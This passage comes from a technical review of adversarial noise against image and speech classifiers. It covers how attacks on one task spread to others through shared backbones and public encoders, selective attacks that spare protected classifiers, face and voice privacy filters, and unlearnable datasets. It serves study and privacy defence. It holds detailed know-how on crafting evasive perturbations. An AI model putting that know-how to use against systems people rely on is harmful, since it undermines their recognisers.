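The two models declined together. At 4/255, which is fairly faint noise, the detector had lost 38% of its score and the segmenter, which was not the target, had lost 32%. None of these budgets disabled the detector while leaving the segmenter largely unharmed. In Rozsa and colleagues' separate face networks, by contrast, noise just large enough to change one answer usually left the others unchanged. One possible reason is that detecting an object and tracing its outline are much more closely related than most pairs of facial attributes.

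It is unclear what "similar" backbones must share. The ResNet50 models have the same design, learned from the same driving scenes, and probably started from the same pretrained weights, as public models of this kind often do. Any of these similarities could make their backbones amplify the same changes. Training ResNet50 models from different random starting weights, on different sets of driving scenes, would help separate the causes.

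### Classifiers built on the same public encoder

Many developers now begin with a public encoder that someone else has trained on a very large collection of images. *Adversarial Attacks on Hidden Tasks in Multi-Task Learning* notes that they often leave its weights unchanged and train only a head, because further training is laborious and expensive. Two unrelated companies that use the same encoder this way can in effect be running one multi-task network.

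*Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* shows how strongly a shared network connects the classifiers built on it. The researchers froze the weights of DINOv2, a public encoder, and trained one head on it to classify images and another to segment them. The noise changed pixel values by a root mean square of about 2.55 levels out of 255. On a 224-by-224-pixel image, that would give an L2 norm of about 3.9, close to Belavadi and colleagues' L2 budget for faces.

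Noise aimed at the classification head cut its accuracy from 96.3% to zero and the segmentation head's mIoU from 81.4 to 19.8. Noise aimed at the segmentation head cut classification accuracy to 40.6%. The researchers describe the spread of such attacks as limited, but losing three-quarters of the segmentation score to an attack on the other head is a large effect. General fragility is an unlikely cause, since heavy JPEG compression and blurring each lowered the two heads' scores by less than two points.

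An attacker can also ignore the heads and choose noise that moves the encoder's features as far as possible from their original values. In the same study, the most effective version of this attack reduced classification accuracy to 0.1% and the segmentation score to 11.6. A similar attack on DINOv2 in an image search system cut the score on the easiest searches from 82.1 to 0.6. *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* reports success with a related method on encoders from ten training methods. These results show how far damage could spread, but they don't measure accidental spread because the attacks are designed to harm everything that uses the encoder.

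Retraining the encoder can reduce the damage, depending on how much of the encoder changes. The DINOv2 experiment tested noise computed on the public version of each encoder against versions that had been trained further. Under noise aimed at classification, a classifier on the unchanged DINOv2 encoder was right on 4.4% of images. Accuracy was still only 5.0% after LoRA, which keeps the original weights and trains small additions to them, but it was 92.0% after all the weights were retrained. For two other encoders, full retraining brought accuracy under attack to about 76%.

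Lei, Yang and Zhang (2026) are less optimistic. In *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders*, they describe attacks on public encoders that still work after developers adapt a model to their own data. But those attacks, too, deliberately target every model built on the encoder, so full retraining may work better against accidental damage.

The retraining result is also relevant to the face experiments, in which all of Belavadi and colleagues' classifiers started from the same pretrained network. If further training changed most of that network, their shared starting point may explain less of the damage than it first appears to. The comparison isn't exact, because the DINOv2 noise was made for an original encoder and applied to a retrained one, while the face noise was made for one retrained network and applied to another. Training on the same photographs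 could have kept the face networks similar, as training on the same driving scenes may have done for Chen and colleagues' models.

Noise can also fool a retrained model without fooling the original. *Bridging the Task Gap* (2025) reports that noise computed on versions of CLIP adapted to particular tasks fooled those versions but not the original CLIP.

The DINOv2 researchers found that noise rarely transferred between different encoders, and transferred inconsistently even between large and small encoders trained by the same method. That seems to conflict with the heavy losses that Chen and colleagues measured between ResNet50 and ResNet101. Their main experiment allowed changes of up to 16/255 per pixel value, twice the limit in the encoder study, so using a different backbone may offer less protection as the noise grows.

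## Can noise be designed to fool one classifier and spare the others?

Noise aimed at one classifier can also fool others, even when each runs on its own network, so sparing the others requires noise designed to be selective. Belavadi and colleagues define the task as finding the smallest change to an image that makes every attacked classifier wrong while keeping every protected classifier right. They solve this exactly for linear classifiers and approximately for deep networks.

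### Exact solutions for linear classifiers

Let each label y be +1 for "yes" and −1 for "no". A linear classifier with weights w and constant b is right about an image x when y(w · x + b) is above zero. The noise δ must therefore meet two sets of conditions:

y(w · (x + δ) + b) ≤ 0 for every attacked classifier

y(w · (x + δ) + b) > 0 for every protected classifier

These conditions are linear because they only multiply the pixel changes by fixed numbers and add the results. If the size of the noise were linear too, the problem would be a linear program, a standard kind of problem that software can solve exactly.

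The L∞ norm is not linear, because it takes the largest of many absolute values. Belavadi and colleagues handle this by adding one more unknown, t, requiring every pixel change to lie between −t and t, and minimising t. For the L1 norm, which is the sum of the absolute pixel changes, they give each pixel its own limit and minimise the sum of the limits. The L2 norm squares the changes, so it needs a different method. In all three versions, the designer can penalise changes to some pixels more than others.

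The smallest change puts the image exactly on the attacked classifier's boundary, and it can leave the image barely on the correct side of a protected classifier's boundary. Saving the altered image in a compressed format might undo the attack or the protection. The designer can prevent this by replacing the zeros in the conditions with a safety margin, though this requires more noise.

Belavadi and colleagues tested the method on 200 images of handwritten digits. They used three linear classifiers, one each for even digits, digits of 5 or more, and zeros. In the L1 test, they attacked "5 or more" and "zero" and protected "even". Accuracy for "5 or more" fell from 88.5% to below 20%, while accuracy for "even" rose slightly. Accuracy for "zero" fell only from 98% to below 90%, but recall, the share of actual zeros that the classifier recognised, fell to 0%. About nine in ten digits are not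 zeros, so a classifier that never outputs "zero" would still be about 90% accurate. The noise seems to have stopped the classifier from recognising zeros without making it mistake many other digits for zeros. That fits a relaxed version of the conditions, also in the study, which only requires an attacked classifier to output "no".

If the noise can be any size, a test with three classifiers and 784 pixels is almost guaranteed to succeed. Some pattern of noise can set the three scores to any values, unless one classifier's weights are a combination of the others'. The test therefore confirms that the method works, but it doesn't measure how much extra noise is needed to spare the other two classifiers.

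### How much extra noise does protection need?

In the earlier example of two linear classifiers, both correctly answer "yes", their weight vectors have length 1, and the cosine between them is 0.645. The attacked classifier has a margin of 1 and the protected classifier a margin of 0.5. Noise of length 1 aimed only at the attacked classifier brings it to its boundary, but also lowers the protected classifier's score by 0.645. That is 0.145 more than the protected classifier's margin, enough to change its answer to "no".

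To make up for this, the designer adds a component perpendicular to the attacked classifier's weights, so that it does not weaken the attack. Each unit of this component can raise the protected score by sin θ, which is 0.764 here, so a length of 0.19 is enough to recover the missing 0.145. By Pythagoras, the total length is √(1² + 0.19²), or 1.018, so keeping the protected answer right takes only about 2% more noise.

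Keeping the protected score exactly where it was takes more, because the added component must make up for the full 0.645. The total length is then 1/sin θ, or 1.31, which is 31% more noise than the unprotected attack. Both costs grow as the two classifiers' weights align. With the same margins, the noise must have these lengths:

| Cosine between the weights | No protection | Protected answer stays right | Protected score stays the same |
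|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.05 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.15 |
| 0.645 | 1.00 | 1.02 | 1.31 |
| 0.8 | 1.00 | 1.12 | 1.67 |
| 0.9 | 1.00 | 1.36 | 2.29 |
| 0.99 | 1.00 | 3.61 | 7.09 |

Protecting a second classifier takes little extra noise unless its weights are nearly parallel to the target's. An attacker with a noise budget of 4 could keep the protected score unchanged while still fooling the target at any cosine up to about 0.97. If the protected classifier's correct answer were "no", keeping it right would take no extra noise, because the attack already pushes its score toward "no".

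With an L∞ budget, avoiding much of the damage to other classifiers may take even less extra noise. In the earlier two-pixel example, the attacked classifier hardly used the second pixel, while the other classifier used only that pixel. Leaving it unchanged avoids all the damage to the other classifier and takes only 1% more noise.

### Combining the losses of deep networks

A deep network's score is not a linear function of the pixels, so linear programming no longer applies. The usual approach is to combine the losses of all the classifiers into one number and run an ordinary attack on that combined loss. Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Friend-safe evasion attack*, proposed adding noise to an image in a way that lets a friendly classifier still classify it correctly. The closely related *Friend-safe adversarial examples in an evasion attack on a deep neural network* describes a battlefield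 on which only the enemy's classifier should fail. On handwritten digits, the attack always fooled the enemy classifier and never the friendly one, although both had learned the same task. A version for face recognition followed in 2019. According to the survey *Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition* (2020), it minimises the sum of a loss for the friendly classifier, a loss for the enemy classifier and a penalty for the size of the change.

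Belavadi and colleagues extended the idea to classifiers of different concepts. They maximise the sum of two averages:

- the average loss of the attacked classifiers, computed with the true labels
- the average loss of the protected classifiers, computed with the labels reversed

For a photograph of someone wearing glasses, the reversed label is "no glasses". Noise that increases the loss for "no glasses" makes the classifier more confident that the person is wearing glasses. Each average has a weight, so the designer can favour the attack or the protection.

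In principle, the designer could recompute the weights on attack and protection at every step to find a direction that helps both. In the two-classifier example, moving the image by equal amounts against the attacked classifier's weights and along the protected classifier's weights lowers the attacked score by as much as it raises the protected score. Belavadi and colleagues skip this search to save time, and normally set both the attack and protection weights to 1.

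Weighting attack and protection equally can work badly with reversed labels. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, the protective push is strongest when the protected classifier is already confidently right and weakest when it is confidently wrong. The attacking push starts weak if the attacked classifier is confident, and grows only as the attack succeeds. In the two-classifier example, the attacking push begins at 0.27 and the protective push at 0.62. Because the two classifiers' weights are aligned, the protective push also raises the attacked classifier's score by 0.62 × 0.645, or 0.40, which outweighs the attacking push of 0.27. The noise therefore makes the attacked classifier's answer more secure, even though noise of length 1.018 could have flipped it without harming the other classifier. Giving the attack four times the weight of the protection would make the combined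 push lower that score instead.

Guo and colleagues set a stricter goal for networks with several tasks. They maximise the attacked task's loss while keeping every other task's loss at or below its value on the original image. They also turn this into a weighted sum of the losses, with a positive weight for the attacked task and negative weights for the protected ones, but they use the true labels throughout. With cross-entropy, the gradient protecting a task therefore shrinks as the network becomes more confident in the correct answer and grows if that confidence falls.

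The researchers first set the weights by hand, increasing a protected task's weight after any attack that had damaged it. Their automatic method makes the same correction during the attack. After each step of PGD, it compares every protected task's current loss with its original loss. It raises the task's weight in proportion to any increase in loss and lowers the weight if the loss has fallen. Each time a task meets its condition, later corrections to its weight become smaller, which keeps the weight from oscillating. These comparisons add very little computing time, since the attack calculates the losses anyway.

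### How well did the attacks work?

On the celebrity photographs, protecting the glasses classifier worked, but it weakened the attack on gender. The L2 attack left the glasses classifier with 99.6% accuracy, while the gender classifier kept 15.31% instead of 3.73%. The age and "pretty" classifiers, which the designer had not listed for protection, stayed damaged at 69.59% and 67.07%. The table compares this with several other attacks from the same study:

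| Attacked | Protected | Gender | Glasses | Age | Pretty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 93.8 | 98.7 | 85.7 | 81.8 |
| Gender | None | 3.7 | 88.4 | 64.1 | 59.6 |
| Gender | Glasses | 15.3 | 99.6 | 69.6 | 67.1 |
| Gender | Glasses, age, pretty | 13.6 | 98.5 | 91.2 | 75.9 |
| Gender, glasses | None | 16.5 | 13.8 | 63.7 | 62.5 |
| Gender, glasses | Age | 47.3 | 28.0 | 97.3 | 72.0 |

Protecting age during an attack on both gender and glasses weakened the attack on gender, leaving the gender classifier with 47.3% accuracy instead of 16.5%. With the much larger L∞ budget, protecting glasses during an attack on gender raised glasses accuracy from 50.45% to 82.28%, while gender accuracy stayed at 0%. The study's text gives this gender accuracy as 41.39%, but its table lists that number for age.

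Changing the weights could make protection much cheaper. In an L2 attack on the UTKFace photographs, Belavadi and colleagues attacked gender and protected age:

| Weight of attack | Weight of protection | Gender accuracy | Age accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 60.9% | 96.3% |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 47.3% | 95.9% |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 36.5% | 95.8% |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 34.2% | 93.4% |
| Plain PGD | None | 33.8% | 82.7% |

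With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the attack was almost as strong as plain PGD, yet it restored more than 10 points of age accuracy. Equal weights, the default, left gender accuracy at 47.6%. The choice of weights may therefore explain much of the attack strength that protection seemed to sacrifice in the other experiments. None of the settings helped the ethnicity classifier, which was not protected and stayed at 78% to 79% accuracy in all four weighted attacks.

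Guo and colleagues' automatic method for protecting the other tasks also weakened the attack only slightly on the indoor photographs of NYUv2. At an L∞ budget of 4/255, the attack cut the segmentation score from 46.56 to 18.33 with protection and to 17.04 without it. With protection, the depth error was 37.45, below its original 40.57, and the surface angle error was 23.31, almost the same as the original 23.41. Without protection, those errors rose to 63.80 and 30.97. Protection weakened the attack more when the L2 noise was larger. At a budget of 10, the segmentation score fell to 12.84 with protection and 7.70 without it.

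Some selective attacks harmed their targets more than unprotected attacks with the same noise budget. On the street scenes of Cityscapes, at 4/255, the disparity error reached 644.12 with the other tasks protected and 490.15 without protection. In the L∞ attacks on UTKFace, Belavadi and colleagues cut age accuracy to 11.3% while protecting gender, compared with 30% under plain PGD. The unprotected attacks could have used the same noise, so a thorough search should have found something at least as damaging. These baselines were probably weaker than they could have been, in which case the comparisons understate how much protecting other tasks weakens an attack.

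### Did the protected classifiers keep their answers?

In many of these experiments, protected classifiers became more accurate than they had been on the original photographs. In the attack on gender and glasses, for example, age accuracy rose from 85.7% to 97.3%. Belavadi and colleagues attribute such increases to the reversed labels. The designer of the noise knows the correct age group and pushes the classifier towards it, so the noise corrects existing mistakes as well as preventing new ones. Their definition of the problem requires this, because every protected answer must be right, including those that were wrong before.

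Noise that raises a classifier's accuracy still changes its answers. With an L∞ budget, the attack on gender and glasses raised the age classifier's accuracy to exactly 100%. The classifier had been wrong on 142 of the 993 photographs, so the noise must have changed 14.3% of its answers. That may please a person who wants companies to estimate her age correctly, but it is less welcome to an operator who expects the classifier to behave as it did in testing, or to an attacker who hopes nobody will notice a change.

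*With False Friends Like These, Who Can Notice Mistakes?* (Tao, Feng and colleagues, 2020) shows how far noise can raise accuracy when its designer knows the labels. The researchers trained a network on CIFAR-10 photographs with random labels, so it learned almost nothing useful and got 9.8% of unaltered test images right. They then used PGD to push each test image towards its correct answer, with an L∞ budget of 8/255, and accuracy rose to 100%. Even a simple untrained network with random weights went from 8.56% to 99.56%. The correct answers came from the noise rather than from anything the networks had learned. If a protected classifier scores 100%, some of its correct answers may also come from the noise.

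The maps of important pixels are also inconclusive. The areas around the glasses stayed bright after the selective attack, which Belavadi and colleagues take as a sign that the noise preserved the features the classifier needs. But a map's total follows the classifier's score, so noise that raises the glasses score must raise that total, even if the classifier no longer uses the image in the same way.

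Better evidence comes from classifiers that had little room to improve. When an attack with protection targeted gender, the glasses classifier went from 980 correct answers out of 993 to 989. The noise therefore changed between 9 and 17 of its answers, or less than 2%, compared with at least 10% without protection. An L2 attack on gender changed 20% of the UTKFace ethnicity classifier's answers without protection and 4% when it protected both age and ethnicity. In these cases, protection preserved most of the answers that the unprotected noise would have changed.

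Protection worked less well for the age classifier with three age groups. An L∞ attack on gender cut its accuracy from 93.4% on unaltered photographs to 43.8% without protection, and to 47.1% when the attack protected age and ethnicity. Part of the reason may be that, for a classifier with more than two answers, the method picks one wrong answer and pushes away from it, which can move the classifier towards another wrong answer. However, the same attack also left the two-group age classifier at only 61.4%, so the number of answers can't be the whole explanation.

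Guo and colleagues' method also uses the true labels, and it improved scores on some protected tasks. When they attacked depth estimation at a budget of 8/255, the segmentation score rose from 46.56 to 52.83. Their condition forbids any increase in a protected task's loss but allows any decrease, so the outputs can change. Their published scores are also averages over many images, which can hide damage to some images if others improve.

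### Side effects when the target is hidden

*Adversarial Attacks on Hidden Tasks in Multi-Task Learning* studies the reverse case, in which the attacker has the shared backbone and can use the other tasks, but has neither the output section under attack nor any labels for its task. For example, an entry system that openly identifies visitors might also secretly estimate their age.

The attack starts by retraining a copy of the backbone on only the visible tasks, so that the copy gradually loses the features needed for the hidden task. The attacker then looks for noise that makes the original backbone's features resemble those of the retrained copy. A stronger version exaggerates the difference between the two sets of features and can add a penalty for errors on the visible tasks.

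Without a penalty, noise aimed at one task also severely reduced accuracy on the others. The researchers measured this on photographs of clothes, which the network classified by garment category, sleeve length and neckline. With category as the hidden task, the stronger attack without a penalty cut category accuracy from 81.83% to 16.00% and average accuracy on the other two tasks from about 78% to 36.16%. An attack with the penalty and twice as much exaggeration left accuracy at 18.88% on category and 93.15% on the other tasks.

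Accuracy on the visible tasks again rose well above its original level, even in some attacks without a penalty. When sleeve length was the hidden task, the basic attack raised accuracy on the other two tasks from about 76% to 99.63%. The researchers suggest this happened because the forgetful copy had learned from data that the original network had never seen. But they used the same tenth of the photographs to retrain the copy and to create the altered images. The copy could have memorised the correct answers for the test photographs, and the noise could then have passed those answers to the original backbone. Creating the noise on photographs that neither network had seen would show how much of the improvement remains.

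### Protection without the labels or the other models

A person altering her own photograph usually knows her age and whether she is wearing glasses. Someone processing thousands of strangers' photographs may not have these labels, and for a judgement such as "pretty" the correct label is unclear. For tasks such as depth estimation, the designer of the noise would need a measured distance for every pixel.

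The designer could instead use the protected classifier's own answer to the original image as the label. This needs no outside information, and the goal becomes preserving the classifier's existing answers, including its mistakes. Accuracy could then no longer rise far above its original level, so a fair test would report the flip rate. The designer could also penalise any change in the protected classifier's score. In the linear example, keeping the score fixed took 31% more noise than the unprotected attack, while keeping the answer right took 2% more. Neither Belavadi and colleagues nor Guo and colleagues report results for a version that preserves the classifiers' own answers.

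A more serious obstacle is that the designer may not have access to the other models. The designer needs the gradient of every protected classifier, and the results above suggest that a classifier left out of the design gets little protection. The shopper in Belavadi and colleagues' example does not know which models the companies use, let alone their weights. She could train her own age classifier as a substitute, but the noise would then spare the companies' classifiers only to the extent that they respond to pixel changes as hers does. In the hidden-task study, the attacker could protect the visible tasks without knowing the weights of their output sections, but had the weights of the backbone that all the tasks shared.

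It may be easier to keep one known classifier working and spoil the image for all others than to fool one and spare the rest. *Variational Feature Compression for Model-Specific Representations* (2026) tries to do this by re-encoding the image for a chosen classifier and discarding other information. The method doesn't require knowledge of the other classifiers, because a general loss of detail is likely to harm most of them. A designer who wants to spare unknown classifiers can't rely on this effect, and has to keep the noise small and hope it doesn't affect them. The re-encoding method was tested only on classifiers that had not been retrained to undo the changes.

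### When is protection impossible?

Belavadi and colleagues argue that protection can become impossible when classifiers use the same features. In their model, each classifier relies on a set of critical features, such as certain pixels. If a protected classifier relies on all the features that the attack needs, any change to them will affect that classifier too. They conclude that protecting more classifiers leaves fewer features to attack, until none remain. They also argue that attacking more classifiers restricts the noise to the features that all of them share.

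This is a useful rule of thumb but not a proof, because it ignores how each classifier responds to a change. If the attacked classifier has the weights (1, 1) and the protected classifier (1, −1), as in an earlier example, darkening both pixels equally lowers only the attacked classifier's score. Sparing the protected classifier then doesn't weaken the attack, even though both classifiers use exactly the same features.

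The argument about attacking several classifiers fails in a similar way, because the same noise can fool classifiers that share no features. If one attacked classifier uses only the first pixel and another uses only the second, noise can fool both by changing both pixels. If their margins were equal, an L2 attack on both would need about 41% more noise than an attack on one, and an L∞ attack would need no more. Shared features can reduce the noise a joint attack needs.

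For linear classifiers, one can determine exactly when protection fails. Suppose the attacked classifier's score changes by the sum of the changes in two protected classifiers' scores. All three correctly answer "yes", the attacked classifier with a margin of 1.2 and each protected one with a margin of 0.5. To flip the attacked classifier's answer, the noise must lower the two protected scores by a total of at least 1.2. At least one of them must therefore fall by 0.6 or more, which flips that classifier's answer too. No noise of any size can spare both protected classifiers, although it could spare one of them.

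More generally, an attack on one linear classifier is impossible if the attacked classifier's push towards the correct answer is a weighted sum, with no negative weights, of the protected classifiers' pushes towards theirs. The protected margins, added up with the same weights, must also be no larger than the attacked margin. Protecting more classifiers gives more ways to meet both conditions, so Belavadi and colleagues are right that it can make the attack impossible. A size limit on the noise can rule out an attack sooner.

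Their own results show no sign of such a limit with up to three protected classifiers. In the L2 attacks on gender, the gender classifier's accuracy was 15.31% with glasses protected, 17.32% with glasses and age protected, and 13.6% with all three other classifiers protected. Attacking more classifiers had a clearer effect. With glasses protected throughout, gender accuracy rose from 15.31% when gender was the only target to 29.41% when age was added, and to 36.35% when "pretty" was added too.

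The formula may have produced much of this difference. It averages the losses within each group, so with three attacked classifiers and one protected classifier, each attacked classifier has a third of the weight of the protected one. With one attacked and three protected, the attacked classifier has three times the weight of each protected one. Repeating the experiment with a constant weight for every classifier would show how much the number of targets matters by itself.

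With deep networks, it is harder to prove that no noise can fool one classifier and spare the others. The linear condition applies only to small changes around one image, because larger noise also changes the gradients. A failed search is not proof, as the example with badly chosen weights shows. A logical link between concepts is not proof either, since Kwon and colleagues' approach separated two classifiers that had learned the same concept. The exception is when a system derives both answers from the same score, such as "under 30" and "30 or over", because any noise that changes one answer also changes the other.

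## Do privacy filters leave the other uses of the data intact?

A privacy filter alters a photograph or recording so that software can no longer detect one attribute, such as the person's gender, while software for other tasks still works. Selective perturbation can do this when the designer has every classifier's weights, but a practical filter must fool classifiers its designer has never seen without disrupting other unseen ones.

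### Photographs of faces

*Anonymizing k-Facial Attributes via Adversarial Perturbations* (Chhabra, Singh and colleagues, 2018) describes a method that lets a user choose which attributes of a face to hide and which to keep. For each photograph, the method searches for noise with a small L2 norm that makes a classifier answer wrongly about the hidden attributes and correctly about the kept ones. An optional term in the search objective protects face matching, in which software decides whether two photographs show the same person.

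On CelebA, the study hid gender, smiling and attractiveness together. The classifier's accuracy on gender fell from 87.7% to 3.9% for men and from 80.4% to zero for women, and its accuracy on the other two attributes fell below 0.5%. The study also hid these three attributes while keeping "heavy makeup" and "high cheekbones". The scores for those two looked much the same as before, but the study doesn't report the classifier's accuracy on them.

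These results come from the classifier that the researchers used to compute the noise. The researchers tested face matching more strictly. The method protected one matcher, OpenFace, but a second, VGGFace, also worked almost as well as before. The noise could easily have harmed VGGFace, because the attribute classifier was a further-trained version of it.

*PrivacyNet* (Mirjalili, Raschka and Ross, 2020) says that noise computed against one attribute classifier doesn't reliably fool others. Its alternative is the semi-adversarial network, which learns to redraw any face so that a gender classifier fails but a face matcher still recognises the person. The designers use those two models only for training, then test the redrawn faces on other models. Training against several different gender classifiers made the network better at fooling new ones. *FlowSAN* (2019) also aimed to fool arbitrary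 gender classifiers.

PrivacyNet extends the method to gender, race and age, in any combination. Its changes aren't limited to faint noise and can leave flaws that a person would notice. The researchers trained it on about 196,000 photographs and measured most of its effects by the equal error rate, which is a classifier's error rate at the threshold where its false positive and false negative rates are equal. Random guessing gives an equal error rate of 50%.

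When PrivacyNet hid gender, an unseen commercial classifier had an equal error rate between 20% and 40%, so it was still right 60% to 80% of the time. Two other unseen classifiers had equal error rates above 60%. Hiding race raised the equal error rate from about 1% to between 10% and 20%. When the filter made faces look old, a commercial age estimator was wrong by about 15 years on most collections, compared with about 5 years when the filter left age alone. Making faces look middle-aged had almost no effect on the estimator.

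Classifiers could still predict the attributes that the filter was not meant to hide about as well as before, and three face matchers not used in training performed nearly as well as on the original photographs. An older method in the same comparison disturbed race predictions whenever it hid gender. When the researchers trained a version of their network without a face matcher, its pictures looked more realistic, but matching declined severely. Protecting one matcher during training thus protected others, whereas Belavadi and colleagues' noise gave little protection to classifiers that they had left out. This may be because all the matchers had learned the same task, while Belavadi and colleagues' classifiers had learned different concepts.

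Much of the recent work protects templates, the lists of numbers that a face-recognition system computes from photographs and stores. *Shielding Latent Face Representations From Privacy Attacks* (2025) reports that templates reveal age, gender and ethnicity even after three kinds of irreversible scrambling, and proposes encrypting them. *A Responsible Face Recognition Approach for Small and Mid-Scale Systems* (2025) trains a personal network for each user instead of storing a template, and reports that attempts to infer gender succeed close to 50% of the time. *TEMPER* (2026) also aims to reduce what templates reveal. These methods leave the photograph unchanged, so they can't harm other classifiers that read it, but they hide nothing from someone who has it.

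### Recordings of speech

Deng, Teng and colleagues (2022) designed *V-Cloak*, a filter that hides a speaker's identity from software but still lets people recognise the voice and speech recognisers transcribe the words. They trained a network to produce the filter's noise quickly enough for live speech. The training loss had terms for fooling one speaker recogniser, preserving one speech recogniser's transcript, and placing the noise where louder sounds mask it.

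On English recordings, V-Cloak raised the average equal error rate of five speaker recognisers, four of which had played no part in training, from about 7% to 46.1%. The word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken, rose only from 6.19% to 7.65%. Without the transcript term in the loss, the word error rate reached 107.66%, which is possible because added words count as errors. Including this term weakened privacy only slightly, since the equal error rate without it was 53.53% and any rate near 50% is close to guessing.

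V-Cloak preserved speech recognition accuracy less well in other languages. It was trained only with an English speech recogniser, and the word error rate rose by about 6.6 points on both French and Italian recordings, compared with 1.5 points on English.

Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Any-to-any Speaker Attribute Perturbation for Asynchronous Voice Anonymization*, built a newer filter that pushes different speakers' recordings towards an average voice, as a speaker recogniser measures it. They compared it with V-Cloak, which they retrained without the transcript term to make its privacy as strong as possible. Both filters used the ECAPA-TDNN speaker recogniser in training. The table gives equal error rates, so higher numbers mean more privacy:

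| Speaker recogniser | Original speech | V-Cloak | Newer filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECAPA-TDNN | 1.46% | 36.97% | 46.79% |
| xi-vector | 2.07% | 26.10% | 37.47% |
| CAM++ | 6.17% | 24.41% | 23.72% |
| ResNet34 | 1.81% | 9.82% | 16.21% |
| ResNet100 | 0.58% | 2.48% | 7.04% |

Both filters largely failed against ResNet100, the strongest recogniser. They worked better against xi-vector, whose encoder has the same structure as ECAPA-TDNN's. Deng and colleagues' results looked better partly because the unseen recognisers in their test were weaker, with error rates of 6% to 11% on clean speech. The noise may also have been louder.

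A privacy filter's noise should disrupt even speaker recognisers that its designer didn't have, while leaving other uses of the data, such as speech recognition, intact. When noise aimed at one model has little effect on others, speech recognisers keep working, but so do those speaker recognisers. Even so, all the filters in the 2025 comparison raised the word error rate of a separate speech recogniser to some extent.

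*Reference-free Adversarial Sex Obfuscation in Speech* (Qu, Panariello and colleagues, 2025) presents RASO, a system that hides a speaker's sex instead of their identity. RASO shifts the voice's average pitch and resonances towards values between those typical of men and women. In training, it pushes a sex classifier's output towards 50–50 while preserving the internal features of a speech recogniser. On the altered speech, a different recogniser's word error rate rose from 1.84% to 2.47%. The sex classifier's equal error rate rose from 7.22% to 55.38%, but this appears to be the same classifier used in training.

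### An accidental effect on speech recognition

*Preemptive defense against re-identification attacks on voice anonymization via adversarial perturbation* (Panariello, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reports unexpected collateral damage. An anonymiser replaces a speaker's voice with an artificial one. To identify the speaker, an attacker can run recordings of likely speakers through the same anonymiser and compare the results with the anonymised speech. The researchers add noise to a person's public recordings so that the anonymiser turns them into largely unintelligible speech and the comparison fails.

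They aimed noise at two anonymisers, called B4 and B5, and checked whether a speech recogniser could still transcribe the public recordings. The noise limits in the table are in the study's own units:

| Noise limit | Attacker's equal error rate, B4 | Word error rate, noise aimed at B4 | Word error rate, noise aimed at B5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 14.33% | 1.85% | 1.85% |
| 0.05 | 19.99% | 2.05% | 1.88% |
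| 0.1 | 30.59% | 2.39% | 1.97% |
| 0.3 | 44.51% | 7.01% | 2.19% |
| No limit | 45.14% | 29.58% | 2.59% |

Loudness can't explain the difference between the last two columns. With no limit on the noise, the speech was 26.7 decibels louder than the noise aimed at B4 and 27.3 decibels louder than the noise aimed at B5. A general loss of sound quality is also an unlikely cause, because the damage depended on the recogniser. A second one had a word error rate of only 6.6% on speech with the unlimited B4 noise.

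Similar backbones don't explain the result either. Only the B4 noise did much harm, although B4 shares no components with the first recogniser, while B5 and that recogniser both have backbones based on a network called wav2vec. Panariello and colleagues say the cause is unclear. Users of the method can still avoid most of the damage by setting a limit of 0.3, which gives almost as much privacy as no limit and adds about 5 points to the word error rate instead of 28.

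### Datasets that resist training

Unlearnable noise is designed to let a publisher show people a collection of images while preventing others from training useful models on it. The publisher adds faint noise to every image and leaves the labels correct. Images with the same label receive similar noise, so a network in training can predict the label from the noise alone and learns little about what the images show. It then fails on ordinary images, which lack the noise.

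Designing this noise is harder when each image has several labels, because one pattern must provide a clue to all of them. Yu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *MTL-UE*, trained a network to produce such patterns. For every possible answer to every label, it learns a list of numbers. It then combines the lists that apply to an image with the image itself to produce noise of at most 8/255 per pixel value. The table gives average accuracy on unaltered CelebA test photographs after training on noisy ones:

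| Noise in the training photographs | One network for 40 attributes | A separate network for each attribute |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.11% | 90.35% |
| EM, an older method | 75.66% | 89.91% |
| AR, an older method | 73.12% | 84.41% |
| MTL-UE-SEP | 58.73% | 76.39% |
| MTL-UE-TAP | 59.51% | 68.65% |

A network can score about 80% by always giving the more common answer for each attribute, so the lower scores suggest that the networks learned something misleading from the noise. Most methods harmed the shared network more than the separate ones. Yu and colleagues suggest that a network with several tasks picks up the noise patterns more easily because the tasks share features.

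The noise also works on network designs other than the one used to create it, but its effect varies. Averaged over five designs, accuracy under MTL-UE-TAP was 64.76% for shared networks and 73.20% for separate ones. The noise was less effective on the one transformer among the five, where accuracy was 76.69% for shared networks and 83.22% for separate ones.

Yu and colleagues also tried to spoil some labels and spare others, using UTKFace photographs labelled by age, race and gender. For the spared label, they replaced the lists for its different answers with their average, so that the noise would not directly indicate the correct answer. Here is how accurately networks learned the spared label:

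| Spoiled labels | Spared label | Shared network, clean | Shared network, noisy | Separate network, clean | Separate network, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age, race | Gender | 92.51% | 88.52% | 91.86% | 90.95% |
| Age, gender | Race | 84.07% | 78.82% | 84.45% | 82.68% |
| Race, gender | Age | 60.32% | 52.64% | 60.46% | 57.11% |

Noise can therefore spoil some labels while leaving another mostly learnable. Accuracy on the spared label fell by 4 to 8 points in a shared network and by 1 to 3 points in a separate one. Accuracy on the spoiled labels fell much further. For age, it fell below 13% whenever age was spoiled. The researchers always spoiled two labels at once, so the effect of spoiling only one on the other two is unknown.

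They attribute the loss in shared networks to a backbone that learns from both the image and the noise. This doesn't explain why separate networks also lost some accuracy, but correlation between the labels might. If the women in the collection tend to be younger than the men, noise that indicates gender is also a clue to age, and a network trained to predict age may learn to rely on it.

Unlearnable noise offers little protection once a trainer also has clean data. In a test on indoor scenes, a network trained only on noisy images labelled 33.1% of pixels correctly. When one training image in five was clean, it labelled 63.5% correctly, compared with 75.0% for a network trained entirely on clean images. Yu and colleagues measured only models trained on the noisy images. But the TAP and SEP versions use the same kind of noise that fools trained classifiers, so they might also disrupt classifiers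 already in use.

### Can an observer recover the hidden attribute?

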